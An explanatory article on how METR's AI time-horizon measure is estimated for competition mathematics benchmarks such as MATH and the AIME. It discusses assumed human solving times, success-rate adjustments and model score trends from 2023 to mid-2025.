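# Time horizon estimates for AI on competition mathematics problems

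## What a time horizon is, and which contests are used

A time horizon measures how hard a task an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by how long the task takes a person. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure for software work in March 2025. Researchers have since applied it to other kinds of problem, including competition mathematics, which covers the timed contests that school students sit, from national qualifying papers to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

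METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended time horizon estimates from software to mathematics. It used nine existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI systems. METR chose benchmarks that allowed some estimate of human solving time and had public scores for many leading systems. Two of the nine consist of contest problems.

### How the horizon comes out of the data

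*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) set out the original procedure for estimating time horizons. The researchers timed people on a set of tasks, then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure. Where a task gave a continuous score, a run succeeded if it reached a threshold chosen to represent human performance. AI systems fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fitted a smooth falling curve to each system's success rate against human time, with time on a logarithmic scale. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

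The curve is a logistic function. Write h for the system's 50% horizon, t for the human time of a task and β for the slope. The predicted chance of success is then

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall as tasks get longer. Each doubling of human time divides the odds by e^β. On METR's software tasks, β averages roughly 0.6, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8.

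For a system with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, a 15-minute task is two doublings below the horizon, and a 240-minute task is two doublings above it.

| Human time of the task | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 60 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 240 minutes | 0.3 to 1 | 23% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings below 60 minutes, or about 12 minutes. That is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is consistent with Kwa and colleagues, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

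The base of the logarithm matters when comparing slopes between papers. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also use base 2. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon at success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which holds for natural logarithms. A base-2 slope of 0.6 is equivalent to β = 0.87 in that formula, which again gives an 80% horizon of 12 minutes.

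A shallow slope makes the horizon nearly meaningless, because human time then hardly predicts whether the system will succeed. With β = 0.25 and the same 60-minute horizon, predicted success falls only from 62% at 15 minutes to 38% at four hours, and the 80% horizon drops to little more than a minute. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half the AI systems on it had slopes below 0.25. Estimating β requires results for individual problems, or at least for groups of easier and harder ones, but many developers publish only an overall percentage. In those cases METR assumed β = 0.6 and searched for the h that reproduced the published score. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong when the horizon is far from the typical length of the problems.

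The method borrows from item response theory, a statistical approach used in many school and university exams, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR instead bases difficulty on how long a task takes humans. This lets METR express ability in minutes, but it assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI.

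Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's data and found that it fails over part of the range. Difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises close to steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A possible reason is that people spend much of a short task on overhead. In 50 recordings reviewed by Kwa and colleagues, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. Contest problems are usually only a few lines long, so this pattern may not hold for mathematics, but many of them do take between 2 and 30 minutes.

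### What the number does not mean

A time horizon uses human time to measure how difficult a task is. The time the AI takes is not used in the fit. People often misread the horizon as the length of time an AI works, or can work, on its own. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, rejected this reading in a post for METR on the measure's limitations (2026). METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, adds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

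A system can also fail tasks shorter than its horizon. The system in the worked example fails nearly one in four 15-minute tasks. The curve averages over tasks that take humans the same time but differ a good deal in how hard they are for a machine, so a system's chance of success on a particular task at its horizon can be far from 50%. METR reports that on software tasks close to its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

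### The software suite behind the best-known figures

Most published horizons come from METR's suite of software tasks, so a comparison with mathematics depends on what that suite contains and on whom METR timed. The original version had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with human times from one minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, which consists of machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66 to cover the shortest times, from 1 to 30 seconds. For example, one task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

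METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average for the longer tasks, gave them the same working environment as the AI systems, and paid bonuses for success and speed. Its own employees did the very short tasks. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that suits times differing by large factors. For the RE-Bench problems, however, METR fixed the human time at eight hours and defined success as reaching the average score of people who had worked for about that long. The researchers estimated the human time for 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable timing.

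Counting only successful attempts lowers the human times. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures because many had causes that do not apply to an AI, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early. They expected this to underestimate the length of long tasks. For AIME-style problems, METR instead used a success-adjusted time, which divides human time by the share of people who succeed.

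The choice of reference solver, the kind of person whose time is used in the calculation, can matter more than any of this. METR had its contractors fix a few real faults in one of its own software projects, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times better. A horizon in minutes therefore means little unless the reader knows what kind of person it is based on. The choice is even wider in contest mathematics, where the reference solver could be anyone from an average entrant to an olympiad medallist.

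Measured human times are scarcest for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, the number with human times of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of human times across the whole suite that rest on a value given by an expert at 29%. Long tasks matter because estimating a horizon reliably requires many tasks near that length that the system sometimes fails. Once a system solves nearly everything in a test, which is called saturation, the fitted curve can still cross 50% beyond the longest task, but that extrapolated horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve and has no observed failures to support it.

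### The contests

The easiest problems come from MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) presented it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, setting aside 7,500 problems for training AI systems and 5,000 for testing them. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty on a scale from Art of Problem Solving, a company that runs courses and forums for contest students. The opening questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, and questions from the AIME, described below, are level 5. Some testers use only the 1,324 level 5 questions in the test set, as in Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*.

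Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students 20 random test problems each from MATH, with one hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8. A three-time IMO gold medallist solved 18 and made arithmetic errors on the other two. An hour for 20 problems is three minutes each, which gives a rough idea of how short most of them are.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a good deal harder. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) invites at least the top 2.5% of AMC 10 entrants and at least the top 5% of AMC 12 entrants. Those invited get three hours for 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The score is the number of correct answers, with no partial credit and no penalty for wrong answers, according to the MAA's contest manual (2008). A blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The questions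 generally get harder as the exam goes on, and the first few are about as hard as the AMC 12, according to Art of Problem Solving's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*.

Three hours for 15 questions is an average of 12 minutes per question. METR treats a task as one piece of work that people could not easily split up and do in parallel, so the whole exam does not count as a three-hour task. By the same rule, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times.

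Several of the AIME-style estimates use practice exams instead of the official one. Chen's *The OTIS Mock AIME* describes an unofficial annual exam that, like the AIME, has 15 questions, a three-hour limit and the same range of answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested AI systems on such exams question by question. With this kind of data, METR can fit a slope instead of assuming one.

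The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for proofs. MAA selects entrants mainly by adding their AMC 12 score to 20 times their AIME score, so each AIME question is worth 20 points. Entrants face six problems over two days, with three in each session of four and a half hours. The USAMO is a step towards selection for the American IMO team, and the IMO has the same timetable. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), each country may send up to six contestants, all still at school or only recently out of it, and they work alone without books or calculators. The problems should be new and must not have been used in any other competition.

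The average of 90 minutes per olympiad problem covers a wide range of difficulty. Epoch AI says each day of the IMO usually has one easy, one medium and one hard problem. In 2024 most contestants solved the first problem of each day, about a third got full marks on the second, and very few solved the third. The third problem's solving rate is low partly because contestants know it is the hardest, and many spend their time on the other two. The low rate may therefore overstate how long the problem would take someone who gave it a full effort.

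Olympiads are marked differently from the other contests. On MATH, a program compares the final answer with the correct one, allowing for differences in format. On the AIME, the answer is a whole number that is either right or wrong. In both cases, a correct answer scores even if the reasoning was faulty. At the IMO, markers appointed by the organisers and the leaders of the contestant's team read each proof separately, then agree on a score from 0 to 7. A correct final answer without a proof earns at most 1 point. Computing a horizon requires classing each attempt as a success or a failure, so anyone using olympiad results must first decide how many points count as a success. The human time for an olympiad problem also covers more work, because the contestant has to prove the answer and write out the proof.

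## How human solving times were assigned to MATH and AIME problems

For METR's July 2025 study, Thomas Kwa, who wrote it, estimated how long each AIME question should take, without timing anyone. Kwa based the estimates on experience, having taken the AIME four times in high school and the USAMO or its junior version three times. For MATH, Kwa solved and timed a small sample of problems. All the mathematics horizons in the study depend on these AIME and MATH times, and METR warned that the trend in horizons is fairly sensitive to the assumed spread of task lengths.

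### Spreading three hours over 15 questions

The AIME times apply to the practice exams that Epoch AI used to test models. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* lists 45 problems, 15 from the 2024 exam and 15 from each of two 2025 exams. Epoch AI rates these problems as harder than MATH level 5.

METR estimated human solving times for AIME problems from the format of the exam, which gives contestants 180 minutes for 15 questions. Contestants should spend more of that time on the later questions, so METR assumed that each question takes a fixed percentage longer than the one before, and that the last takes five times as long as the first.

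These assumptions fix all 15 times. There are 14 steps from question 1 to question 15, so each step multiplies the time by the fourteenth root of 5, which is 1.122. If question 1 takes a minutes, the whole exam takes

$$a\,(1 + 1.122 + 1.122^2 + \dots + 1.122^{14}) \approx 37.8\,a$$

Setting this equal to 180 gives a = 4.8 minutes for question 1. Question 8 is halfway along, so its time is √5 times as long as question 1's, or 10.6 minutes. Question 15 gets 23.8 minutes.

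The factor of five and the even spacing are both judgements. The times are also only what a sensible contestant would set aside for each question, whether or not they solve it. Question 15 is assigned 24 minutes, for example, but most contestants do not solve it.

### Dividing by the share who succeed

To allow for failures, METR divided each question's time by the probability that a contestant who scores roughly 10 out of 15 would solve it. METR estimated that such a contestant would be in about the top 250 in the United States. Using assumptions about question difficulty in the style of item response theory, it estimated that this contestant solves question 1 with probability 0.98 and question 15 with probability 0.10. The division raises the time for question 1 from 4.8 to 4.9 minutes and the time for question 15 from 23.8 to 238 minutes, or almost four hours.

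METR defines the result as the expected human time spent when people drawn at random try a problem, one after another, until somebody solves it. Suppose each person succeeds with probability s. On average it takes 1/s people to get one success, so there are (1 − s)/s failures before it. If a successful attempt takes t minutes and a failed one takes f minutes, the expected total is

$$t + \frac{1-s}{s}\,f$$

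When failed attempts take as long as successful ones, f equals t and the total simplifies to t/s, which is METR's formula. For question 15, that means nine failed attempts and one successful one, each taking 23.8 minutes.

The time spent on failed attempts therefore makes up nine tenths of the 238 minutes, and nobody measured it. If contestants who fail give up after 5 minutes, the total is 69 minutes. If they keep going for an hour, the total is more than nine hours. Some contestants counted as failing question 15 spent no time on it because they never reached it. The formula also assumes that people recognise the right answer when they find it, but AIME contestants get no feedback during the exam.

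The adjustment to 238 minutes helps reflect how hard question 15 is. Without it, the question would count as a 24-minute task even though nine in ten strong contestants fail it, and a model that solved it would get little credit. But 238 minutes is not the time one contestant would need to solve the question, since a contestant who has the right idea may finish in 20 minutes and another may never find it.

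### How much the division and the choice of contestant matter

METR gives success rates only for the two ends of the exam. One way to fill in the rest is to assume that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount with each question. This gives question 8 a success rate of 70% and the contestant an expected score of 9.3, close to the 10 that METR had in mind.

With those rates, dividing the times lengthens a model's horizon, and the effect is smaller for weaker models. Assuming a slope of β = 0.6, a model that answers 90% of the questions correctly has a 50% horizon of 2.4 hours if the times are left undivided and 7.4 hours if they are divided, about three times as long. A model that answers half the questions correctly has a horizon of 11 minutes without the division and 20 minutes with it. These figures are illustrative and don't come from METR's fit, which estimated a slope from the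 data. Both horizons for the 90% model are extrapolated, since they lie well beyond the longest question on their own scale.

The choice of reference solver has an even larger effect. METR acknowledged that the times would be shorter if they were based on top AIME scorers, and said it chose the 10-point contestant to be roughly consistent with the people its software and MATH times are based on. The table keeps the 180-minute allocation and question difficulties the same and changes only the ability of the contestant whose success rates are used.

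| Success rates used | Question 1 | Question 8 | Question 15 | Horizon of a model scoring 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (no division) | 4.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes | 24 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Contestant scoring about 14 | 4.8 minutes | 10.9 minutes | 34 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| Contestant scoring about 9 | 4.9 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 7.4 hours |
| Contestant scoring about 5 | 5.5 minutes | 44 minutes | 27 hours | 36 hours |

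The estimated times for easy questions hardly change with the choice of contestant, because nearly everyone who qualifies can solve them, but the times for hard questions change greatly. A contestant scoring about 5 solves question 15 about once in 70 attempts, so the formula adds up about 70 attempts of 24 minutes each. A stronger contestant would probably also work faster, which the table doesn't account for. The same model could therefore be given a horizon on AIME problems of seven hours, under three hours, or a day and a half, depending on the contestant chosen.

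Dividing also makes progress look faster, because it widens the range of times across the questions from a factor of 5 (2.3 doublings) to a factor of 49 (5.6 doublings). If the best models went from a 50% chance of solving question 1 to a 50% chance of solving question 15 in one year, the horizon would have doubled every 5.2 months on the undivided times and every 2.1 months on the divided ones. Part of the very fast growth that METR reported for the AIME, with a doubling time of about three months, therefore comes from the choice of scale. The improvement in scores is real either way, but the number of doublings it represents depends on how steeply human success is assumed to fall through the exam.

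### Timing the MATH problems

MATH has no time allocation, so Kwa wrote a simple app and worked through problems from the training set. METR reports that Kwa continued until there were four examples at each of the five difficulty levels, and got 24 of 28 problems right. Kwa used no calculator or other tools, to match contest rules.

METR then assumed that the times within each level are lognormally distributed, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This gives each level a range of times with a long tail of slow problems. Finally, METR divided the times at each level by Kwa's success rate at that level. Kwa answered 86% of the problems correctly overall, and dividing by that overall rate would lengthen the times by only about 17%, compared with the tenfold increase for AIME question 15.

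Unlike the AIME estimates, these are real timings, but there are very few of them. If problems within a level typically differ from one another by a factor of two, four examples leave the level's typical time uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. Each level also spans seven subjects, which four problems cannot cover. Hendrycks and colleagues rated difficulty within each subject, so the hardest prealgebra problems and the hardest precalculus problems are both level 5. The timings also come from one experienced contestant, so they don't show how much solving times vary between people.

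The hour-long test that six students took for Hendrycks and colleagues gives some idea of that last point. Dividing the hour by the number of correct answers gives the time spent per success, which is METR's success-adjusted time averaged over the test.

| Student | Correct out of 20 | Time per correct answer, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dislikes mathematics | 8 | 7.5 minutes |
| Ambivalent | 13 | 4.6 minutes |
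| Likes mathematics (two students) | 14 and 15 | 4.3 and 4.0 minutes |
| Repeated USAMO participant | 18 | 3.3 minutes |
| Three-time IMO gold medallist | 18 | 3.3 minutes |

The times are upper limits because a student may have finished early. On MATH, the time per success is only a little over twice as long for a student who dislikes mathematics as for an IMO medallist. The choice of reference solver matters far more on the last questions of the AIME, where weaker contestants almost never succeed. Success rates also depend on the time limit. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that an expert given enough time should in theory reach 100%.

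### Guessing, and the two ways of fitting a horizon

With human times in place, METR could fit the logistic curve to the models' results. It first added an allowance for lucky guesses. If a guess succeeds with probability c, the usual way to include it is

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (1-c)\,p(t)$$

where p(t) is the logistic curve for a task of human time t. METR set c to 1/1000 for the AIME and to zero for MATH, where the model has to produce an answer freely. On a multiple-choice test with four options, c is 1/4, and a model facing a task right at its horizon would get it right 62.5% of the time. On the AIME the corresponding figure is 50.05%. The allowance therefore makes no practical difference to a model with a reasonable score, though it keeps a single lucky answer from counting for much when a model can solve almost nothing.

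For the Mock AIME, METR had Epoch AI's results for each question, so it could estimate both the horizon and the slope. It used maximum likelihood, choosing the pair of values that made the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. The slope is steeper when a model's errors are concentrated in the late questions than when they are spread across the exam.

With 45 problems, this works best for models of moderate ability. A model that scores 90% gets only four or five problems wrong, so its slope depends on where in the exam those few fall. METR still found that slopes on the Mock AIME were consistent between weaker and stronger models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, human time stopped predicting the best models' results as their scores approached the ceiling. The consistency on the Mock AIME is evidence that the assumed times at least roughly track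 difficulty for AI systems. It cannot show that the times are correct in minutes, because doubling every time would double the horizons but leave the slopes unchanged.

MATH scores came from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and METR removed systems that used code or other tools. METR did not have individual results for MATH, which it listed among the data it would still like to obtain, so it had to use the fixed slope of 0.6. A computer search then finds the horizon at which the predicted chance of success, averaged over the human times, equals the model's actual score. If the average is too low, the search tries a longer horizon, and if it is too high, a shorter one. Only one horizon matches, because a longer horizon always raises the predicted score.

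That answer depends heavily on the fixed slope when a score is high. With the divided times, the model that scores 90% on the AIME has a horizon of 7.4 hours if β = 0.6 but only 3.1 hours if β = 1.2. A steep curve can average 90% and still cross 50% soon after the hardest questions, while a shallow curve with the same average crosses 50% at a much longer time. A perfect score has no finite horizon under this method, whatever the slope.

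Fixing the slope at 0.6 distorted METR's results on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems where the true slope is much steeper. It made OpenAI's o4-mini look much further ahead of earlier models than it was. On METR's own software suite, horizons estimated from overall scores were within a factor of two of the original ones, and usually within 25%, but 0.6 is the average slope of that suite.

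METR also tried the fixed-slope method on AIME scores collected from other sources. The resulting horizons rose faster than those from Epoch AI's question-by-question data, probably because the collected scores lacked models from early 2024. This comparison tests the fitting method but not the human times. METR published its code with the study, so other researchers can substitute different times and slopes.

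### Measured times from the practice exams

Some measured times exist for the Mock AIME. Chen (2025), in *OTIS Mock AIME 2025 Report*, published timings from volunteers who tested the problems before the two 2025 exams, which supply 30 of the 45 problems in Epoch AI's set. The volunteers used a timer and could not see a problem before starting it. Chen gives the median time among those whose first answer was correct. Chen (2026), in *OTIS Mock AIME 2026 Report*, does the same for the following year's exam, which came after METR's study.

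The comparison below uses METR's times before division by success rates, because Chen's medians leave out failed attempts. Each figure is an average over five questions, with two exceptions. One late question in the first 2025 exam and one in the 2026 exam have no median because no volunteer solved them on the first try.

| Questions | METR's assumption | 2025, first exam | 2025, second exam | 2026 exam |
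| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | 6.1 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| 6 to 10 | 10.8 minutes | 5.9 minutes | 5.9 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| 11 to 15 | 19.2 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 11.3 minutes |

The volunteers were faster than METR assumed, especially on the early questions. Their median times for the second 2025 exam add up to 88 minutes, about half of the three hours that METR divided among the questions. A log-linear fit to the medians also rises more steeply, by a factor of 9 to 14 from the first question to the last, depending on the exam, compared with the factor of 5 that METR assumed.

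These times have several weaknesses as a replacement for METR's numbers. Volunteers had 10 to 30 minutes per problem, depending on how hard its author thought it was, so the data exclude slower solutions. They could also submit unlimited answers, so they had less reason than contestants to check their work. Few people solved the hardest problems, and the median for question 14 of the second 2025 exam is one person's time. Chen published the figures mostly for amusement and advised readers not to take them too seriously, partly because the volunteers often worked on drafts that differed from the final problems. The fastest time for one late question is seven seconds, too short for anyone to have solved it from scratch.

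The success rates are better supported because they come from the contests themselves. About 80 students officially sat the first 2025 exam and 115 the second, with average scores of 7.9 and 8.9. In 2026, 108 students sat the exam under contest conditions and also averaged 8.9. Across the three groups, between 82% and 93% of students solved question 1, and between 3% and 6% solved the hardest question. These students were a little weaker than METR's 10-point contestant, so METR's range of 98% down to 10% looks reasonable, if slightly high for the hardest questions.

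METR's times follow the question numbers more closely than difficulty does. On the first 2025 exam, 29% of students solved question 14, more than solved any of questions 10 to 13. In 2026, 19% solved question 15 but only 6% solved question 14. Assigning times by position therefore gives some easy problems long times and some hard ones short times. These errors weaken the apparent link between human time and AI success, which tends to make the fitted slopes too shallow.

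The practice exams also differ from the real AIME, whose format METR used to set the times. Chen, posting as vEnhance, announced that the first 2025 exam would be perhaps two to four problems harder than the real one and that the second would stay closer to it. Chen also recalled judging the 2024 exam about 2.5 problems harder than an average AIME. A contestant who scores 10 on the real AIME would therefore score lower on much of Epoch AI's set, and the lower success rates would lengthen the adjusted times. Some editors of the 2024 exam thought its problems depended more on one or two key ideas and less on long calculation than real AIME problems do. Such a problem could be quick for those who see the idea and nearly impossible for everyone else, in which case dividing by the success rate changes the result most.

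Combining the volunteers' times with the contestants' success rates gives an alternative set of adjusted times. The two versions compare as follows for the second 2025 exam, which is the closest to a real AIME. METR's success rate for question 8 is again the value that results if the log-odds fall evenly.

| Question | Assumed time and success rate | Assumed adjusted time | Measured time and success rate | Measured adjusted time |
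| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.8 minutes, 98% | 4.9 minutes | 1.2 minutes, 93% | 1.3 minutes |
| 8 | 10.6 minutes, 70% | 15 minutes | 8.4 minutes, 80% | 10 minutes |
| 15 | 23.8 minutes, 10% | 238 minutes | 13.6 minutes, 4% | 312 minutes |

The measured time for question 15 is little more than half the assumed time, but the lower success rate more than offsets this. With all 15 measured values and β = 0.6, a model that scores 90% has a horizon of about 6.5 hours, close to the 7.4 hours from the assumed values. A model that scores 50% has a horizon of about 9 minutes instead of 20. This suggests that METR's assumptions were roughly right for strong models but overestimated the horizons of weak ones, so the growth between them may have been even faster than METR estimated. However, the agreement for strong models is fragile because it depends mainly on three late questions, which only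 nine volunteers in total solved at the first attempt.

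## The rise from minutes to hours, 2023 to mid-2025

In the spring of 2024, the best AI systems solved about three quarters of MATH problems but only the easiest AIME questions. A year later, they solved nearly all of MATH and about nine in ten AIME questions. Their 50% horizon on the AIME rose in that time from about a minute to several hours, based on how long METR assumed the problems take humans. Much of the rise came with reasoning models, language models trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024.

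### Scores from GPT-4 to o4-mini

OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code and results, has MATH scores going back to November 2023, when a preview of GPT-4 Turbo solved 64.3% of the problems. The April 2024 version solved 73.4%, and GPT-4o, released in May, solved 76.6%.

The AIME was far harder for these models. In the results table of OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o scores 9.3% on the 2024 exam with one attempt per question, though the accompanying text gives 12%, or 1.8 of 15 questions. The table also lists 44.6% for o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 74.4% for o1 itself, which came out in December 2024.

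OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model with adjustable reasoning effort, on January 31, 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported that it matched o1 on the AIME at medium effort and beat it at high effort. A later OpenAI chart shows o3-mini scoring 87.3% on the 2024 exam. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on April 16, and OpenAI (2025) described o4-mini as the best model it had benchmarked on the 2024 and 2025 exams. The online directory There's An AI For That lists scores of 91.6% for o3 and 93.4% for o4-mini on the 2024 exam.

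| Model | Release | MATH | AIME 2024 | 50% horizon implied by the AIME score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (preview) | November 2023 | 64.3% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 73.4% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 76.6% | 9.3% | 1 minute |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 85.5% | 44.6% | 15 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 96.4% | 74.4% | 1.6 hours |
| o3-mini (high effort) | January 2025 | 97.9% | 87.3% | 5 hours |
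| o3 (high effort on MATH) | April 2025 | 98.1% | 91.6% | 9 hours |
| o4-mini (high effort on MATH) | April 2025 | 98.2% | 93.4% | 13 hours |

The last column applies METR's fixed-slope method to the AIME scores, using β = 0.6 and METR's success-adjusted times. METR's own figures come instead from Epoch AI's question-by-question results on the Mock AIME. METR plotted those figures as points on a chart and summarized the leading horizons in mathematics, science questions and software together as 50 to 200 minutes or more.

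By the time o1 appeared, MATH no longer separated the best models, as OpenAI noted when it turned to the AIME. MATH scores after that are of little use for estimating horizons, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose every MATH problem took a person three minutes and β were 0.6. GPT-4 Turbo's 64.3% would then give a horizon of 6 minutes, GPT-4o's 76.6% a horizon of 12 minutes, o1's 96.4% more than two hours, and o4-mini's 98.2% five hours. OpenAI tested models from o1 onward on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of the dataset, so a difference of nine problems between o1 and o4-mini more than doubles the horizon.

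Horizon estimates also depend on test conditions. OpenAI's announcement of o1 reports a MATH score of 60.3% for GPT-4o, compared with 76.6% in simple-evals. The difference may come from the prompts or the model versions, since OpenAI's scores for three versions of GPT-4o range from 68.5% to 76.6%. Under the three-minute assumption, the lower score would reduce GPT-4o's horizon from 12 minutes to 5.

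### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out its reasoning in a long chain of thought before answering. Its AIME accuracy rose smoothly with more of this training, and also with more computing power spent on each question after training. OpenAI released o1-preview four months after GPT-4o, and it solved almost five times as many AIME questions.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly 10 times as much training compute to match o1 on MATH level 5 and the Mock AIME. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's earlier models to their benchmark scores, used the curve to find the compute at which a conventional model would reach o1's score, and divided that by the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4o. Epoch AI had no Mock AIME result for o1 at high effort, so it relied on other versions for that benchmark.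 The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the cost of training.

Part of that gain comes from longer answers. Epoch AI could separate this effect from that of reasoning training in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which runs with or without extended reasoning. Compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gain was again around tenfold, within a range from 1 to 100, and reasoning training and longer answers contributed about equally. Extended reasoning made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer. The estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Epoch AI also had few models to fit and did not account for other improvements in training methods, so the tenfold figure is only rough.

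Conventional models kept improving but stayed well behind reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 87.1% on MATH, about level with o1-preview, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained it with more compute than it used for its reasoning models. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scored 39.6% on the AIME in tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models independently, which was below o1-preview's score from seven months earlier.

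GPT-4.1's score still implies a horizon of about 11 minutes, compared with one minute for GPT-4o, so by this method conventional models also gained more than three doublings in 11 months. The size of that gain is doubtful because the two scores come from different testers and GPT-4o's horizon is below the length of the shortest AIME question, where the fixed slope turns small differences in score into large differences in minutes. Even so, reasoning training does not account for the whole rise.

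A similar acceleration appears outside mathematics. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, compared with 6 points a year for conventional models. However, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in the index to April 2024, five months before that release, and the acceleration in METR's software time horizons to October 2024.

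A reasoning model's AIME score depends on how much computing the tester allows. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 exam with one attempt per question, 83% with the most common answer out of 64 attempts, and 93% when a separately trained scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. Under the table's assumptions, these scores correspond to horizons of 1.6, 3.3 and 12 hours. METR's definition of a horizon does not specify which is right.

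Tthe use of tools widens the range further. AiNews reported that o4-mini scored 92.7% on the 2025 AIME without tools and 99.5% when it could run Python code. OpenAI warned against comparing the two figures, since a computer makes the exam easier. The fixed-slope method would convert these scores into horizons of about 12 hours and about 300 hours, although the exam lasts three hours.

### How fast the horizon grew

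In May 2025 Kwa posted a preliminary comparison of several domains and found that horizons on contest mathematics had grown about 50-fold in a year, or one doubling every 2.1 months. Kwa then switched to Epoch AI's results for individual questions and adjusted the human times for success rates, which brought the AIME trend closer to the trends in other domains. By July METR estimated that horizons on the Mock AIME were doubling about every three months, or growing 16-fold in a year.

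METR based this rate only on models whose horizon exceeded every earlier one. It fitted a line of joined straight segments to them, then measured how long the smoothed line took to rise from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of question lengths, or across a smaller range if the models did not cover all of it. The doubling time therefore describes growth within the range of the questions, and it depends much less than the top horizons do on how far the best models had gone beyond question 15. At that rate, the 5.6 doublings from question 1 to question 15 would take about 17 months.

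The same trend looks much steeper when calculated from overall scores. In the table above, the horizon rises from one minute for GPT-4o to 13 hours for o4-mini in 11 months, doubling about every five weeks. METR's trend from AIME scores collected online was also steeper, probably because it lacked models from early 2024. Without them, the trend line starts just before the jump of late 2024 and omits the slower months before it.

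Estimating a time horizon from overall scores also requires assuming a slope, which matters most for models that score near 0% or 100%. METR's three-month figure is based on question-by-question data, so it is the better of the two estimates, though it still depends on the assumed human times.

The results also fit the assumption that problems that take people longer are harder for AI. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* notes that language models in mid-2024 could solve only the easiest problems on the AIME and similar contests, so progress since then has largely come from solving harder ones. METR's steady slopes on the Mock AIME are also consistent with this assumption.

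Progress in mathematics generally may still be slower than one doubling every three months. METR pointed out that benchmarks are easy to run and score, which makes it easier to train models on similar tasks, and that people may tend to build benchmarks in areas where progress is about to happen.

### Which horizons go beyond the longest question

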